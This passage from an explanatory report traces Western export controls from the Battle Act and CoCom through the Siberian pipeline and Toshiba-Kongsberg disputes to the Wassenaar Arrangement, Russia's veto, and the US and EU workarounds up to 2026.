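The threat may still have had some effect. Washington asked the Western European governments to freeze the shipments they had promised before 1952 while both sides reviewed them, and the governments dropped about a quarter of them. The State Department also published the destination, contents and value of the sales that presidents had excepted, and OTA thought the publicity might have deterred some other sales. But Washington had excused five countries within a year, Italy twice, so none of them had much reason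 to expect a cutoff over an ordinary industrial sale. The law remained in force until October 1979, when a new export control act replaced it, according to a note in the U.S. Code (2010).

### American parts and American permission

Washington also had leverage over allied firms that used American products. Its re-export controls required an American licence to resell American items from one foreign country to another. A French company that had bought an American instrument under licence and wanted to resell it to Poland had to apply to the Commerce Department, just as an American exporter would. The rules also covered some foreign machines that contained American parts, and some that were made using American technical data.

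This gave the United States more power than its veto in Paris. The veto applied only to goods on CoCom's lists, but the American list was longer, so Washington could hold up an ally's sale of goods that CoCom did not restrict. It could also act against a firm without going through the firm's government. The Commerce Department could add a company that broke the rules to its Table of Denial Orders, and any firm that joined that company in a forbidden export deal would face penalties too.

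Allies accepted these controls at first because they had little choice. The United States was then the only source of many advanced products, according to *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*, a chapter of the 1987 National Academies panel report. Countries that depended on American aid and protection were also not inclined to object.

By the 1980s, European and Japanese firms were making goods as sophisticated as American ones, and American permission mattered less. The National Academies panel found that foreign firms in CoCom countries often ignored the re-export rules, especially when a product contained little American material or the American part was no longer recognisable. Canada, France, Japan, Britain and West Germany all objected to the American claim of jurisdiction, and Canada, France and Britain had passed laws to protect themselves from it. Even Canada, which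 cooperated more than most, disagreed with Washington about what counted as American. Canada held that an American item lost its identity if a Canadian firm changed it materially and American parts made up less than 80% of the new product, while the United States in effect treated the item as permanently American.

Firms that did apply often faced long and unpredictable waits. West German officials told OTA that the United States might refuse a licence for political reasons that made no sense abroad, and they did not want decisions to depend on the current state of human rights in the Soviet Union. French officials suspected a commercial motive. They said American companies could supply the East through their European subsidiaries, with European credit, while the American government held up French competitors by delaying their re-export licences.

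One of the best-known refusals doesn't fit this theory very well. In July 1978 President Carter stopped the American company Sperry-Univac from selling a computer to TASS, the Soviet news agency. He changed his mind the following April, but Sperry-Univac eventually lost the contract to a French firm because American policy had been erratic.

The 1987 panel thought the resentment was out of proportion to the burden on foreign companies. It attributed the resentment to principle, as allies saw the controls as a violation of their sovereignty and a sign that Washington did not trust them. The panel largely agreed about the mistrust, because it could find no other plausible reason for America to control the re-export of goods that CoCom members already controlled. In February 1986 the European Parliament urged member states to pass laws like Britain's to block American restrictions. The panel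 also warned that the rules could push the development and sale of some technology towards countries with weaker controls.

### What members and neutral countries got in return

The largest benefit of an alliance with the United States was military protection. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno point out that CoCom's members also belonged to alliances organised against the Soviet Union, either NATO or the American alliance with Japan. Repeated crises over Berlin, Cuba and the Middle East reminded them why they needed that protection. The United States also transferred military technology directly to its allies, and it would have struggled to justify this to Americans if those allies were passing similar technology to Moscow.

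OTA thought American protection and postwar aid had given Japan a habit of following Washington that lasted well into the 1960s. Japan also had its own quarrels with the Soviet Union. The two countries had no peace treaty and disputed some northern islands and fishing grounds.

Members also had easier access to American goods, although trade among them never became entirely licence-free. The United States and Canada had dropped nearly all licensing between them under an arrangement that began in 1941. In 1985 Congress created a general licence that let American firms ship less sensitive controlled items to other CoCom countries without applying. For most other exports to these countries, the Commerce Department now had 15 working days to answer an application, or 30 if it told the applicant it needed longer. If it missed the deadline, the exporter could treat the licence as granted.

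The same law offered these terms to countries outside CoCom that adopted comparable controls. Washington had long made side deals with neutral suppliers. Lind and Mastanduno mention early deals with Sweden and Switzerland, and later ones with Austria, Finland and South Korea as technology spread. The neutrals had a practical reason to cooperate. Because they lacked export controls like CoCom's, the American rules on foreign goods made with American technical data affected their firms more than most.

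The United States wanted these countries to do four things:

- stop unauthorised re-exports of CoCom goods to the Soviet bloc
- check how buyers there used the goods that did get permission
- control equivalent products made by their own firms
- help with enforcement

By 1987 no agreement came close to meeting all four conditions. Austria, for example, enforced the re-export conditions set by the country that had supplied an item, and Austrian importers promised to observe them. But Austria restricted exports of its own goods only to prevent shortages or price swings. The agreements with the other European neutrals also mostly left out domestically made products. Such agreements could stop an American machine from reaching Moscow through Vienna, but they did not prevent an Austrian company from selling Moscow a similar machine of its own instead.

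### Coercion or consent?

Historians disagree about how much of the allies' cooperation was voluntary. Adler-Karlsson stressed coercion, especially the threat to cut off aid. OTA similarly credited American economic leverage with creating CoCom and holding it together in the early years. Bown (2023), in *The Return of Export Controls*, makes the milder argument that the allies' financial dependence made unanimity easy at first and that American interests had a disproportionate influence on the lists.

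The political scientist Michael Mastanduno put more weight on bargaining, shared interests and American leadership. His *Trade as a strategic weapon* (1988) examined the common belief that the American state was weak at home but powerful abroad. His later book, *Economic Containment*, examined how the governments built effective cooperation in CoCom. *America's Commercial Cold War*, a later doctoral dissertation, argues that presidents wanted central control of trade policy but never got it, because power was too widely spread within their own government and across the alliance.

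The embargo list more than tripled between November 1949 and November 1951, while annual aid fell by more than half, so aid alone cannot easily explain the list's growth. The Battle Act was only a few weeks old in November 1951, and its embargo lists had not yet taken effect. The Korean War, which began in June 1950, fits the timing better, because the allies tightened the embargo most when they had a new reason to fear a communist attack. Coercion may still have played a part, since the allies needed the aid and Congress had attached conditions to it even before the Battle Act.

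#### The cuts of 1954 and 1958

If American aid gave Washington control of the lists, the allies should have had trouble shortening them while the aid continued. In February 1954, British Prime Minister Winston Churchill told Parliament that "a substantial relaxation" of the controls would be beneficial. The next month, Harold Stassen, who administered both American foreign aid and the Battle Act, visited Churchill at Chequers (The Spectator, 1954).

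American officials had their own reasons to compromise. That year an intelligence estimate, the State Department's *Consequences of a Relaxation of Non-Communist Controls on Trade*, projected that if the allies controlled only a short list of arms, atomic materials, advanced equipment, ships and a few other goods, the European Soviet bloc would gain $300 million to $600 million a year, or a quarter to a half of one per cent of its output. Most CoCom governments already thought that the lost trade and political trouble at home outweighed what the existing controls achieved. The analysts expected that a shorter list would probably make members cooperate better on the controls that remained. In May, Stassen (1954) told Congress that the kind of goods traded with the East mattered more than the amount.

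Stassen and the British trade minister, Peter Thorneycroft, agreed on the cuts in London in early July, but the Americans would not yet say when they could take effect. According to the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in France*, a telegram sent that week, they first wanted to see what happened in Indochina and to get CoCom's agreement on better enforcement. On 13 July Thorneycroft told the Commons that there was still no date for the cuts (Hansard). Two weeks later he announced "substantial results", although the governments were still arguing about the sale of ships (Hansard). The deal did not cover the controls on China.

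By August the embargo list was more than a third shorter than it had been in March. American aid to Western Europe was still $2.9 billion that year, well above the region's trade with the East. A supporter of Adler-Karlsson could reply that economic aid, the kind that gave Washington leverage, had halved since 1953. Even so, the cuts to the list look much more like the result of bargaining than of obedience. Britain got a shorter list, and the United States got a delay, a promise of better enforcement and continued controls on China.

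The second big cut, in 1958, again shortened the list by more than a third, but it is less useful for settling the dispute. Aid had been falling substantially since 1955, so both theories would predict weaker American influence. OTA attributed the shorter lists to easier relations with the Soviet Union and to pressure from CoCom's European members in general, so it is hard to separate France's contribution from Britain's, though both had led the opposition to the stricter list for China in 1957.

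The evidence suggests that aid helped the United States get its allies into CoCom and gave its early proposals extra weight. Aid did not let Washington decide how many items the lists would include once the allies felt safer.

### Why the committee outlived the aid

OTA thought that by 1979 growing ties with the East had eliminated whatever leverage the United States once had through aid. Yet the officials it interviewed in West Germany, France and Japan still found CoCom useful. The interviews were not a systematic sample, but the answers were fairly uniform. No official in Bonn or Paris questioned the need to keep military technology from communist countries. They complained mainly about dual-use goods, slow procedures and American behaviour.

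Members also found the committee useful for reasons that had little to do with the United States. Some West German officials believed that without CoCom the Japanese would be less careful about selling strategic technology to Eastern Europe, which seemed far away from Tokyo. The embargo list gave Japan a convenient excuse to refuse if China or the Soviet Union pressed it to sell ships or aircraft of obvious military value. A French official valued CoCom because it slowed the transfer of technology.

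The allies also gave up fairly little by joining. Trade with the Warsaw Pact made up at most 10% of member countries' total trade, and the embargo covered only part of it. After the cuts of the 1950s, the list was closer to what the allies were willing to control anyway. They could still veto additions, and they usually got the exceptions they requested.

A government that left CoCom could sell whatever it liked to the Soviet Union, but rival exporting countries might then do the same. Inside CoCom, a decision applied to every member at once, so a government could restrain its own firms with some confidence that the others would restrain theirs. West German and French officials told OTA that their firms watched foreign rivals for breaches of the embargo, for purely commercial reasons.

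## What happened when Washington punished allied firms?

In 1982 the United States penalised six firms in Western Europe for supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. The European governments backed the firms, and Washington dropped the sanctions less than three months after the first penalty. Five years later it targeted Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway over machine tools used in a Soviet shipyard. This time the Japanese and Norwegian governments agreed that the firms had broken the rules, and both countries tightened their export controls.

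### The Siberian pipeline

The pipeline was to carry natural gas about 3,500 miles from northern Siberia to Western Europe. West Germany approved the project in July 1980. President Carter did not object, but President Reagan did, and he proposed other energy sources that the West Germans found inadequate (Perlow 1983, *Taking Peacetime Trade Sanctions to the Limit*). European and American companies had already signed contracts for the equipment when Poland's government imposed martial law in December 1981.

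Reagan held the Soviet Union responsible for the crackdown, and on 30 December he embargoed American equipment and technology for moving oil and gas. European firms were building gas turbines under licence from General Electric to drive the pipeline's compressors, and the embargo stopped General Electric from shipping the rotors, the turbines' spinning cores. But some rotors had already reached John Brown in Britain and Nuovo Pignone in Italy, and Alsthom-Atlantique, a newly nationalised French company, had a licence to make them itself. The French company could therefore backfill the American supply, as often happens under export controls, but it would be using American technology to do so.

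In January 1982 the European Community's foreign ministers said they did not intend to undermine the American sanctions. They adopted no serious sanctions of their own, however, and Washington increasingly suspected that European firms would find a way round the embargo. On 18 June Reagan extended it to three kinds of sale to the Soviet Union:

- oil and gas equipment sold by foreign subsidiaries of American companies, even if it contained nothing American
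- American equipment resold by any foreign firm
- foreign equipment made with American technical data under a licensing or royalty arrangement (a forerunner of today's Foreign Direct Product Rule)

The new rules applied even to contracts signed before the first embargo. The Commerce Department estimated that they affected about 13 licensees and 7 subsidiaries.

The official aim was still reconciliation in Poland, but by then some of Reagan's officials mainly wanted to reduce Soviet earnings of foreign currency so that Moscow would have less to spend on its military. The Heritage Foundation's *Standing Firm on the Pipeline* (1982) defended the sanctions on similar grounds and warned that Europe might come to depend on Soviet gas. The European Community (1982) answered that Soviet gas would supply less than 4% of its total energy consumption in 1990, when deliveries would peak.

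Europe was in a deep recession, and the contracts were large. AEG-Kanis, part of a struggling West German group, stood to lose an order for 47 turbines worth 650 million marks, which threatened more than 1,000 jobs. The British were also angry that the United States was still selling wheat to the Soviet Union. Margaret Thatcher, one of Reagan's closest allies, said Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend". Lind and Mastanduno report that the French foreign minister said the policy might prove to be "the beginning of the end of the Atlantic Alliance".

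### Firms with two sets of orders

Britain used a blocking law, which lets a government forbid firms to obey a foreign state's orders. Parliament had passed the Protection of Trading Interests Act in 1980, largely because of American antitrust lawsuits. The Act let a minister declare that a foreign measure threatened British trading interests and then direct particular firms not to comply. The government issued an order making that declaration on 30 June 1982. The trade minister, Peter Rees, told the American commerce secretary, Malcolm Baldrige, about it in Washington, according to Hansard (1982). In August the government directed John Brown and three other companies to disregard the embargo.

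France went further on 23 August, when it formally requisitioned the services of Dresser France, the subsidiary of a Texas company, and ordered it to finish and deliver its compressors. Employees who refused could face civil and criminal penalties. Spokesmen for the two main French opposition groups said the order might be illegal, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US readies pipeline penalties* (1982).

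Dresser France had contracted to supply 21 compressors, using technology that its American parent had licensed to it in 1976. On 26 August, under close police supervision, workers loaded the first three onto a Soviet ship. Two hours after it sailed, the US Commerce Department asked for an order denying Dresser France all American export privileges, and got it the same day. The company could no longer take part in any transaction involving goods or technical data exported from the United States. Appleton (1984), in *Dresser Industries*, lists the penalties that followed:

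| Firm | Equipment shipped | Denial order |
|---|---|---|
| Dresser France | 3 compressors | 26 August |
| Creusot-Loire (France) | the same 3 compressors, as contractor | 26 August |
| Nuovo Pignone (Italy) | 2 turbines | 4 September |
| John Brown (Britain) | 6 turbines | 9 September |
| AEG-Kanis (West Germany) | 2 turbines | 5 October |
| Mannesmann (West Germany) | the same 2 turbines | 5 October |

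Twelve days after the first order, Washington softened the penalties, limiting the ban on Dresser France to oil and gas equipment and technology. According to Perlow, officials feared that a full ban would severely damage John Brown, which was already in financial trouble, and embarrass Thatcher.

The penalties also hurt American exporters, because the European firms could no longer buy from them. Baldrige estimated that the orders would cost four of the firms between $75 million and $600 million each in lost sales over three years, and American companies about $600 million. Richard Lesher, the head of the US Chamber of Commerce, had complained to the White House in July that the controls were unilateral, extraterritorial and retroactive, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). The Christian Science Monitor's *The pipeline quagmire* objected that the sanctions hit American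 and allied companies instead of the Soviet Union.

### Did the United States have the right?

The American legal case rested on the Export Administration Act of 1979, which let the president restrict exports by anyone "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" if this would significantly further American foreign policy. The act did not define who that covered. Regulations under an older law, the Trading with the Enemy Act, had covered foreign companies that Americans owned or controlled, and the administration read the 1979 act in a similar way. It also claimed authority over products made abroad with American know-how, and some foreign licensees had promised in their contracts to follow American export rules.

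The European Community sent Washington a long legal reply in August. The Community argued that a state may normally regulate conduct on its own territory and the conduct of its own nationals elsewhere, and that the June rules fitted neither principle. In the *Barcelona Traction* case, the International Court of Justice had determined a company's nationality chiefly by its place of incorporation and registered office. By that test, Dresser France was French, regardless of who owned its shares. The Community also argued that goods and technology had no nationality, so a French firm did not come under American law by using an American design, and that a private contract could not give the United States powers that international law denied it.

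The Community also considered two disputed grounds for jurisdiction. Under the protective principle, a state may act against certain foreign conduct that threatens its security. But Reagan had used the foreign policy section of the act, not the national security section, which made this argument hard for Washington to use. The effects doctrine covers foreign conduct that has direct, foreseeable and substantial effects inside the state. In the Community's view, selling turbines to Siberia had no such effects on the United States.

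Some of the Community's best arguments came from American practice. When the United States embargoed grain sales to the Soviet Union and trade with Iran, it allowed firms to honour existing contracts. It also had a law to stop American companies from joining other countries' boycotts. Washington was therefore asking European firms to serve a foreign government's trade policy in a way it would not accept from American firms.

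Dresser made some of the same points in the American courts. It argued that the act gave the president less authority abroad for foreign policy than for national security, and that France had compelled the shipment. The government replied that Dresser France had not tried hard enough to escape the French order and had even encouraged it. The courts refused to suspend the penalties, but they had not decided how far the act reached abroad when the sanctions ended.

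#### The Sensor ruling

A Dutch court did answer the question, in a dispute between two companies. In 1982 a French firm, CEP, ordered 2,400 strings of geophones, which detect vibrations in the ground, from Sensor Nederland for delivery to the Soviet Union. After several weeks Sensor said it could not deliver because, as the subsidiary of an American corporation, it had to respect the June embargo. CEP sued, according to Quimbee's *Compagnie Europeenne des Petroles S.A. v. Sensor Nederland B.V*, a case summary for law students.

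On 17 September the District Court in The Hague ordered Sensor to deliver. The court considered the nationality principle, the protective principle and the effects doctrine (*Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV*, 1992). It found that none of them justified applying the embargo to a Dutch company in this case.

The ruling bound only the parties, and the Commerce Department could still penalise Sensor. But it showed that the American embargo might not excuse a European firm for breaking a contract, even when the firm's own government had not ordered it to deliver. An American parent therefore could not count on its European subsidiary being free to obey the embargo.

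### What Washington got for lifting the sanctions

On 13 November 1982 Reagan announced in a radio address that he was lifting the sanctions. He said the allies had reached "substantial agreement" on a tougher economic policy towards the Soviet Union. They would sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied other sources, strengthen controls on strategic goods, and work towards a common policy on export credits.

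Three hours later the French foreign ministry said that France was not a party to the agreement. The French had seemed to support it all week, according to Perlow, but they objected to Reagan announcing it together with the end of the sanctions. France had always maintained that the sanctions were illegal and that Washington should withdraw them without getting anything in return, but Reagan needed to show that he had obtained something.

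The allies' concessions were modest in any case. They kept their existing contracts, and the pipeline went ahead. They had begun strengthening controls on strategic goods at CoCom's ministerial meeting in January 1982, five months before the June rules, so little of that can be attributed to the sanctions. Their promises on credit and new gas purchases were closer to what Washington wanted, and the crisis may have helped secure them.

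The Soviet Union had other ways of getting gas to Europe. The Community pointed to spare capacity in existing pipelines and warned that the embargo would encourage the Soviets to develop their own turbines. Something similar had happened in the early 1960s, when the United States pressed West Germany to cancel sales of wide-diameter pipe. George Ball, a senior American diplomat at the time, recalled the Soviet ambassador later thanking him because the embargo had forced his country to build its own pipe factories. The ambassador had reason to say this even if it wasn't true, but the Soviets were reportedly developing a rotor factory in Leningrad in 1982.

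### Toshiba, Kongsberg and the Baltic Shipyard

The Toshiba case began between 1982 and 1984, when Toshiba Machine, half owned by the electronics group Toshiba, secretly supplied eight large milling machines that went to the Baltic Shipyard in Leningrad. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms manufacturer, provided the computerised controllers. Four of the machines could move along nine axes at once and the other four along five. The more axes a machine controls together, the more accurately it can cut a complicated curved surface, such as a ship's propeller blade. A smoother, better-shaped propeller makes less noise, which makes a submarine harder to detect because navies find them mainly by listening.

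CoCom's rules prohibited the sale, and the employees involved knew it. Two Japanese trading companies, C. Itoh and the much smaller Wako, helped arrange the deal. The export application described the nine-axis machines as simpler large vertical lathes and included a signed contract as evidence. The Japanese trade ministry accepted the application, so the case never reached CoCom.

Toshiba had turned down earlier Soviet requests. It changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling the Soviets similar equipment in breach of CoCom's rules, according to Lind and Mastanduno.

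By the end of 1986 the Americans had learned of the deal from Hitori Kumagai, a Wako employee. The Pentagon investigated and sent its findings to the Japanese government in March 1987. Japanese police searched Toshiba Machine on 30 April and arrested two executives four weeks later. In March 1988 the Tokyo District Court fined the company 2 million yen and gave the executives suspended prison sentences of ten months and one year. The charges concerned the false application.

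The political punishment was harsher. In the summer of 1987, the Senate voted to ban all Toshiba and Kongsberg products from the American market, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with hammers for the cameras, and Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. Japan's trade minister travelled to Washington to apologise. Toshiba then spent heavily on lobbying, arguing that it should not be held responsible for what a separate company had done.

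The lobbying had some success. The trade act that Congress passed in August 1988 banned imports for three years, but only from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading subsidiary. It also barred both parent companies from US government contracts for the same period, with exceptions for purchases such as defence equipment and spare parts. Toshiba could still sell televisions and computers to American consumers.

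Japan and Norway had already changed their laws before the 1988 sanctions. In 1987 Japan raised the maximum prison sentence from three years to five for export violations that endangered international security, let the government ban offenders from exporting for longer, and hired more licensing staff. Norway passed a new law on strategic exports that December. The threat of a much wider import ban may well have caused these reforms, but the sanctions themselves came too late to have done so.

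#### How much quieter did the submarines become?

The Pentagon concluded that the sale had helped the Soviet Union rapidly make its attack submarines quieter. Congressman Duncan Hunter said that American submarines could now detect Soviet ones at only half the previous distance, and that the United States would need 30 new submarines, costing $30 billion, to compensate. Lind and Mastanduno also treat the effect as established, writing that the machines produced quieter propellers for submarines that NATO's sensors then could not track.

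The timing makes such a large effect doubtful. Soviet submarines had begun getting quieter in the late 1970s, before Toshiba's machines arrived. John Walker, an American naval officer who spied for Moscow from the late 1960s, had revealed to the Soviet navy how easily the Americans could hear its submarines. Soviet engineers could also reduce noise by isolating the engines and other machinery from the hull. The new machines probably helped the shipyard make better propellers, or make them more quickly, but their contribution is hard to separate from everything else the Soviets were doing.

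The Baltic Shipyard also had French machines. A Norwegian police investigation found that Kongsberg had supplied controllers for 32 French milling machines sold to the Soviet Union in 1975 and 1976, most of them with five axes. Three went to the shipyard to make propellers. Ten more French five-axis machines followed in 1983 and 1984, nine of them for Leningrad. None matched the nine axes of Toshiba's best machines. French officials played down the breach, saying that the machines were only "slightly above" CoCom's limits, that détente had been in fashion, and that CoCom did not work very well anyway.

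### Why the results differed

In 1982 Washington was trying to overturn a policy that its allies had openly chosen, whereas in 1987 it was complaining about a breach of rules that Japan and Norway had accepted. So Tokyo could prosecute Toshiba Machine under Japanese law without conceding that American law applied in Japan. The French government could not have punished Dresser France without penalising it for carrying out a contract that the government supported.

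The allies' behaviour in CoCom supports this explanation. After martial law was declared in Poland, the United States proposed adding oil and gas equipment to the embargo list. The allies resisted, even though they were tightening CoCom's other controls at the time. The National Academies panel attributed CoCom's revival to a shared belief that advanced dual-use technology could strengthen the Soviet military. That belief survived the quarrel over the pipeline. Since the same governments accepted one set of controls and rejected the other, general American influence over them cannot explain the difference.

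The French case complicates this account. French firms had sold restricted machines to the same shipyard, but Congress did not name them in the 1988 sanctions. Breaking an agreed rule was evidently not enough to bring an American penalty. The Toshiba machines were more advanced and the evidence of deception was strong, but Japan was also an easier target in the late 1980s, when many members of Congress were already angry about its trade surplus.

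Toshiba also had more to lose than the European firms. It sold consumer goods all over the United States, and the Senate was threatening to shut it out of that market. The pipeline penalties cut European firms off from American supplies, which was serious for some of them, but Washington quickly narrowed the penalties for fear of ruining John Brown. The European governments were also defending contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars and a new source of energy, while Japan had no comparable national interest in the sale of eight milling machines.

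The number of allies resisting may also have mattered. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany resisted together, and Washington could not punish all of them without damaging NATO. Japan and Norway each faced the Americans largely alone. Quieter Soviet submarines were also a direct military danger to Japan and Norway, whereas a gas pipeline threatened them only indirectly, if at all.

These explanations are hard to separate with only two cases. An agreed rule best explains why Japan could respond with police, courts and a stricter law. Fear of losing the American market probably explains much of Japan's speed. Japan had missed the false application for years, but its police raided Toshiba Machine within about six weeks of the Pentagon's report.

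Congress wrote something like this distinction into the 1988 act. For future cases, the act required the president to penalise a foreign firm if it broke its own country's CoCom controls and the breach substantially improved Soviet capabilities in a critical field such as submarine warfare. This rule would not have covered the firms that supplied the Siberian pipeline, because their governments had approved the sales.

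## What replaced the Coordinating Committee, and why was it not used for China?

The members of the Coordinating Committee dissolved it in March 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement took over part of its work in 1996. Wassenaar's members share a list of sensitive goods, but each government decides for itself who may buy them. The Arrangement names no target country, so a member can sell a listed chipmaking machine to China without breaking any commitment. Russia is also a member and has blocked additions to the list since 2022, so the United States and its partners now write similar controls into their own laws.

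### The end of CoCom

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, many American allies wanted to bring Russia and the other new states into the world economy and saw CoCom as an obstacle. Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* predicted in 1992 that the committee was unlikely to last much longer, because Western Europe had little reason to continue the embargo without a direct military threat. Washington was ambivalent too, as Casey recounts, and by 1993 the members had agreed to dissolve the committee.

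That November the seventeen members began negotiating a successor. They agreed to keep their restrictions until they had one, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Wassenaar Arrangement*. CoCom stopped work on 31 March 1994. Until the new body began, each government was supposed to apply the restrictions through its own licensing system, but the committee in Paris no longer ruled on exception requests. The former members and several other countries, including Russia, agreed on the new arrangement in December 1995 and adopted its founding document in July 1996.

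The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a separate body founded in 1974, took over CoCom's atomic energy list. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced the industrial list with a narrower list of dual-use goods, and it also keeps a munitions list.

Wassenaar resembles the Nuclear Suppliers Group more than it resembles CoCom. The Group and two bodies founded in the 1980s, one for missiles and one for chemical and biological weapons, tried to stop dangerous kinds of trade without singling out countries. They wanted as many suppliers as possible to join and gave no member a veto over another's sales. Some American policymakers hoped to merge all these bodies into one, which might have given Wassenaar more political weight, but the American agencies involved did not want to give up their areas of authority.

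### What Wassenaar's members promise

| | CoCom | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The Soviet Union, its allies and China | No named country |
| Members | 17 at most, nearly all military allies of the United States | 42, including Russia and India but not China |
| Changing the list | Every member must agree | Every member must agree |
| Selling a highly sensitive item | Any member could veto the sale | The exporting government decides |
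| A sale that another member has refused | The government could not license it | The government can still license it |
| How other members learn of a sale | They reviewed the request beforehand | The exporting government reports certain sales afterwards |

SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes the commitments in today's export control regimes as politically rather than legally binding. CoCom's commitments were not legally binding either, but its members had promised to let their partners judge individual sales. Wassenaar's members have never made that promise.

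The Wassenaar Arrangement's stated aim is to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of weapons and dual-use goods. Under its founding documents, it is not directed against any state or group of states and should not impede "bona fide civil transactions". The American chip controls fit these terms badly because they single out China and cover commercial products. Other members don't have to accept Washington's argument about military use.

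Suppose the etching machines in the earlier example of backfilling are on the Wassenaar list, and both the American and the Japanese firm apply for licences to sell them to the Chinese chipmaker. The American government refuses, but the Japanese government decides that the buyer's chips will go into phones and cars, and approves. The Japanese firm can then sell all 100 machines without either government breaking its Wassenaar commitments.

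The shared list is still useful, because it makes the Japanese firm apply for a licence and gives officials in Tokyo a legal opportunity to refuse it. Members can also control more than the list requires, and Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*, a July 2026 analysis calling for a new chip regime, describes the list as a floor and not a ceiling. But the list only obliges governments to consider a sale, not to block it.

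Membership also matches the chip industry poorly. The United States, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea all belong, but Taiwan, the home of TSMC, does not. Singapore and Malaysia, two of the countries where American officials worry most about diversion, are not members either.

American officials understood these limits early. John Holum, a State Department adviser, told the Senate in 2000 that "Wassenaar is not and cannot be COCOM." The following year, the Senate Banking Committee called it "the least effective" of the multilateral regimes, partly because members could undercut one another. That summer Kenneth Juster, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, said he was exploring arrangements among a few key countries. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American government turned its attention to terrorists and other non-state groups, a problem that suited Wassenaar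 better, and Congress criticised the Arrangement much less until the 2010s.

### How Russia blocks the list

Wassenaar's experts review proposals during the year, and the members approve changes at a meeting in Vienna, usually in December. As in CoCom, a single objection stops a proposal. Each government must then write the approved changes into its own law. The United States published its main rule on the December 2011 changes in July 2012, according to the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012). A new control can therefore take more than half a year to reach exporters after the members agree on it.

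For a long time the list kept growing despite Russia's membership. In 2013, for instance, Britain and France won agreement to add certain surveillance and intrusion software. Relations worsened after Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and worsened far more after it invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. Most members regard the 2022 invasion as a breach of Wassenaar's principles, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Multilateral export controls*, but Russia kept its seat and its veto.

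Just Security reports that Russia has since vetoed updates and blocked controls on emerging technologies. The European Commission, the EU's executive, is more cautious. Its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) says the regimes made only a limited number of changes in 2024 because Russia's behaviour had made agreement difficult. The best guide to what Russia stopped is the set of items that the EU later adopted without it. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) lists them:

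- quantum computers and related technology
- equipment and materials for making and testing chips
- advanced computing chips and electronic assemblies
- high-temperature coatings
- additive manufacturing (3D printing) machines and materials
- peptide synthesisers, which assemble short chains of amino acids

The members have agreed on some changes despite the blockade. At their meeting in late 2022, nine months after the invasion, they added controls on supersonic flight technology and a type of submarine motor, and updated the entry for high-performance computers, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022). The changes in its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) look more modest. Members revised entries for lasers, cameras, parachutes and seabed surveying equipment, among others, and removed some temperature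 sensors and underwater lights. The statement mentions neither chips nor quantum computers. The next regular meeting is due in December 2026, with South Korea in the chair.

Russia's veto over the Wassenaar list mainly makes it harder for Western governments to coordinate controls on sales to other countries, including China. It does little to help Russia buy these goods itself, because the United States already requires a licence to send Russia anything on the Commerce Control List, normally refuses it, and persuaded 37 other countries to commit to similar controls soon after the invasion.

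Removing Russia would make the Wassenaar list easier to update, but Wassenaar would still not work like CoCom, because the remaining 41 members would have no common policy on China and each would issue its own licences.

### The same controls under separate laws

Governments that agreed on a new control could adopt it without waiting for Russia to agree. In September 2024 BIS adopted such controls on quantum computers, some advanced chipmaking equipment, metal 3D printing, and the technology for gate-all-around transistors, a design used in the most advanced chips. Its *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies* (2024) says the new controls had "broad technical agreement among our international partners", several of whom had already announced or adopted their own.

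Most of the new American controls apply worldwide. Exporters now need a licence even for Australia, Canada and Britain, which are normally exempt, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*. But the rule created an exception, called Implemented Export Controls (IEC), for countries with equivalent controls of their own.

An American firm can ship a controlled part for a quantum computer to Italy without applying for a licence if BIS has decided that Italy's control on that part matches the American one. Otherwise, the firm has to apply. BIS keeps a table of which countries qualify for which items, so a country might qualify for quantum parts but not for chipmaking machines. Congress had offered countries outside CoCom a similar bargain in 1985.

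The first countries in the table were Australia, Japan and close Western European allies, according to *Qualms About Quantum*, a note by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. That left out South Korea and Taiwan, two of the most important chip producers. BIS's *Updated License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024) added entries for Denmark, Finland and Japan on 17 September. The BIS regulation still used that version of the table in April 2025.

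The exception gives allies a reason to match American controls, because it saves their companies time and paperwork when they buy certain American goods. This is probably not a strong incentive, since a government whose firms earn billions of dollars from Chinese chipmakers is unlikely to give up those sales for it alone. The exception works best for countries that already want the same controls.

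#### How the EU got round the veto

The European Union, unlike the United States, faced a legal obstacle to adding controls on its own. EU countries share a common dual-use list, but the Commission can generally add items only to reflect commitments that member states have accepted in international regimes. Russia's veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement therefore held up the EU's list too.

France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden each adopted their own controls on emerging technologies, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*, though their wording and coverage could differ. WorldECR describes a resulting loophole in which a company in an EU country with no control on an item could buy it from another EU country and then export it from the EU. Each government can choose to close this loophole by requiring licences for goods on another EU country's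 national list. The Commission publishes the lists together to make this easier, most recently in July 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026).

In May 2024 EU ministers promised to work on bringing the controls that Russia had blocked into EU law, according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024). A year later the member states found a way to do it under existing law. On 23 May 2025 they told the Commission that they had all accepted commitments to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission read the law generously and treated these as regime commitments, even though the items were not on Wassenaar's own list. Its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) took effect that November and binds all 27 member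 states, including Cyprus, the only one outside Wassenaar.

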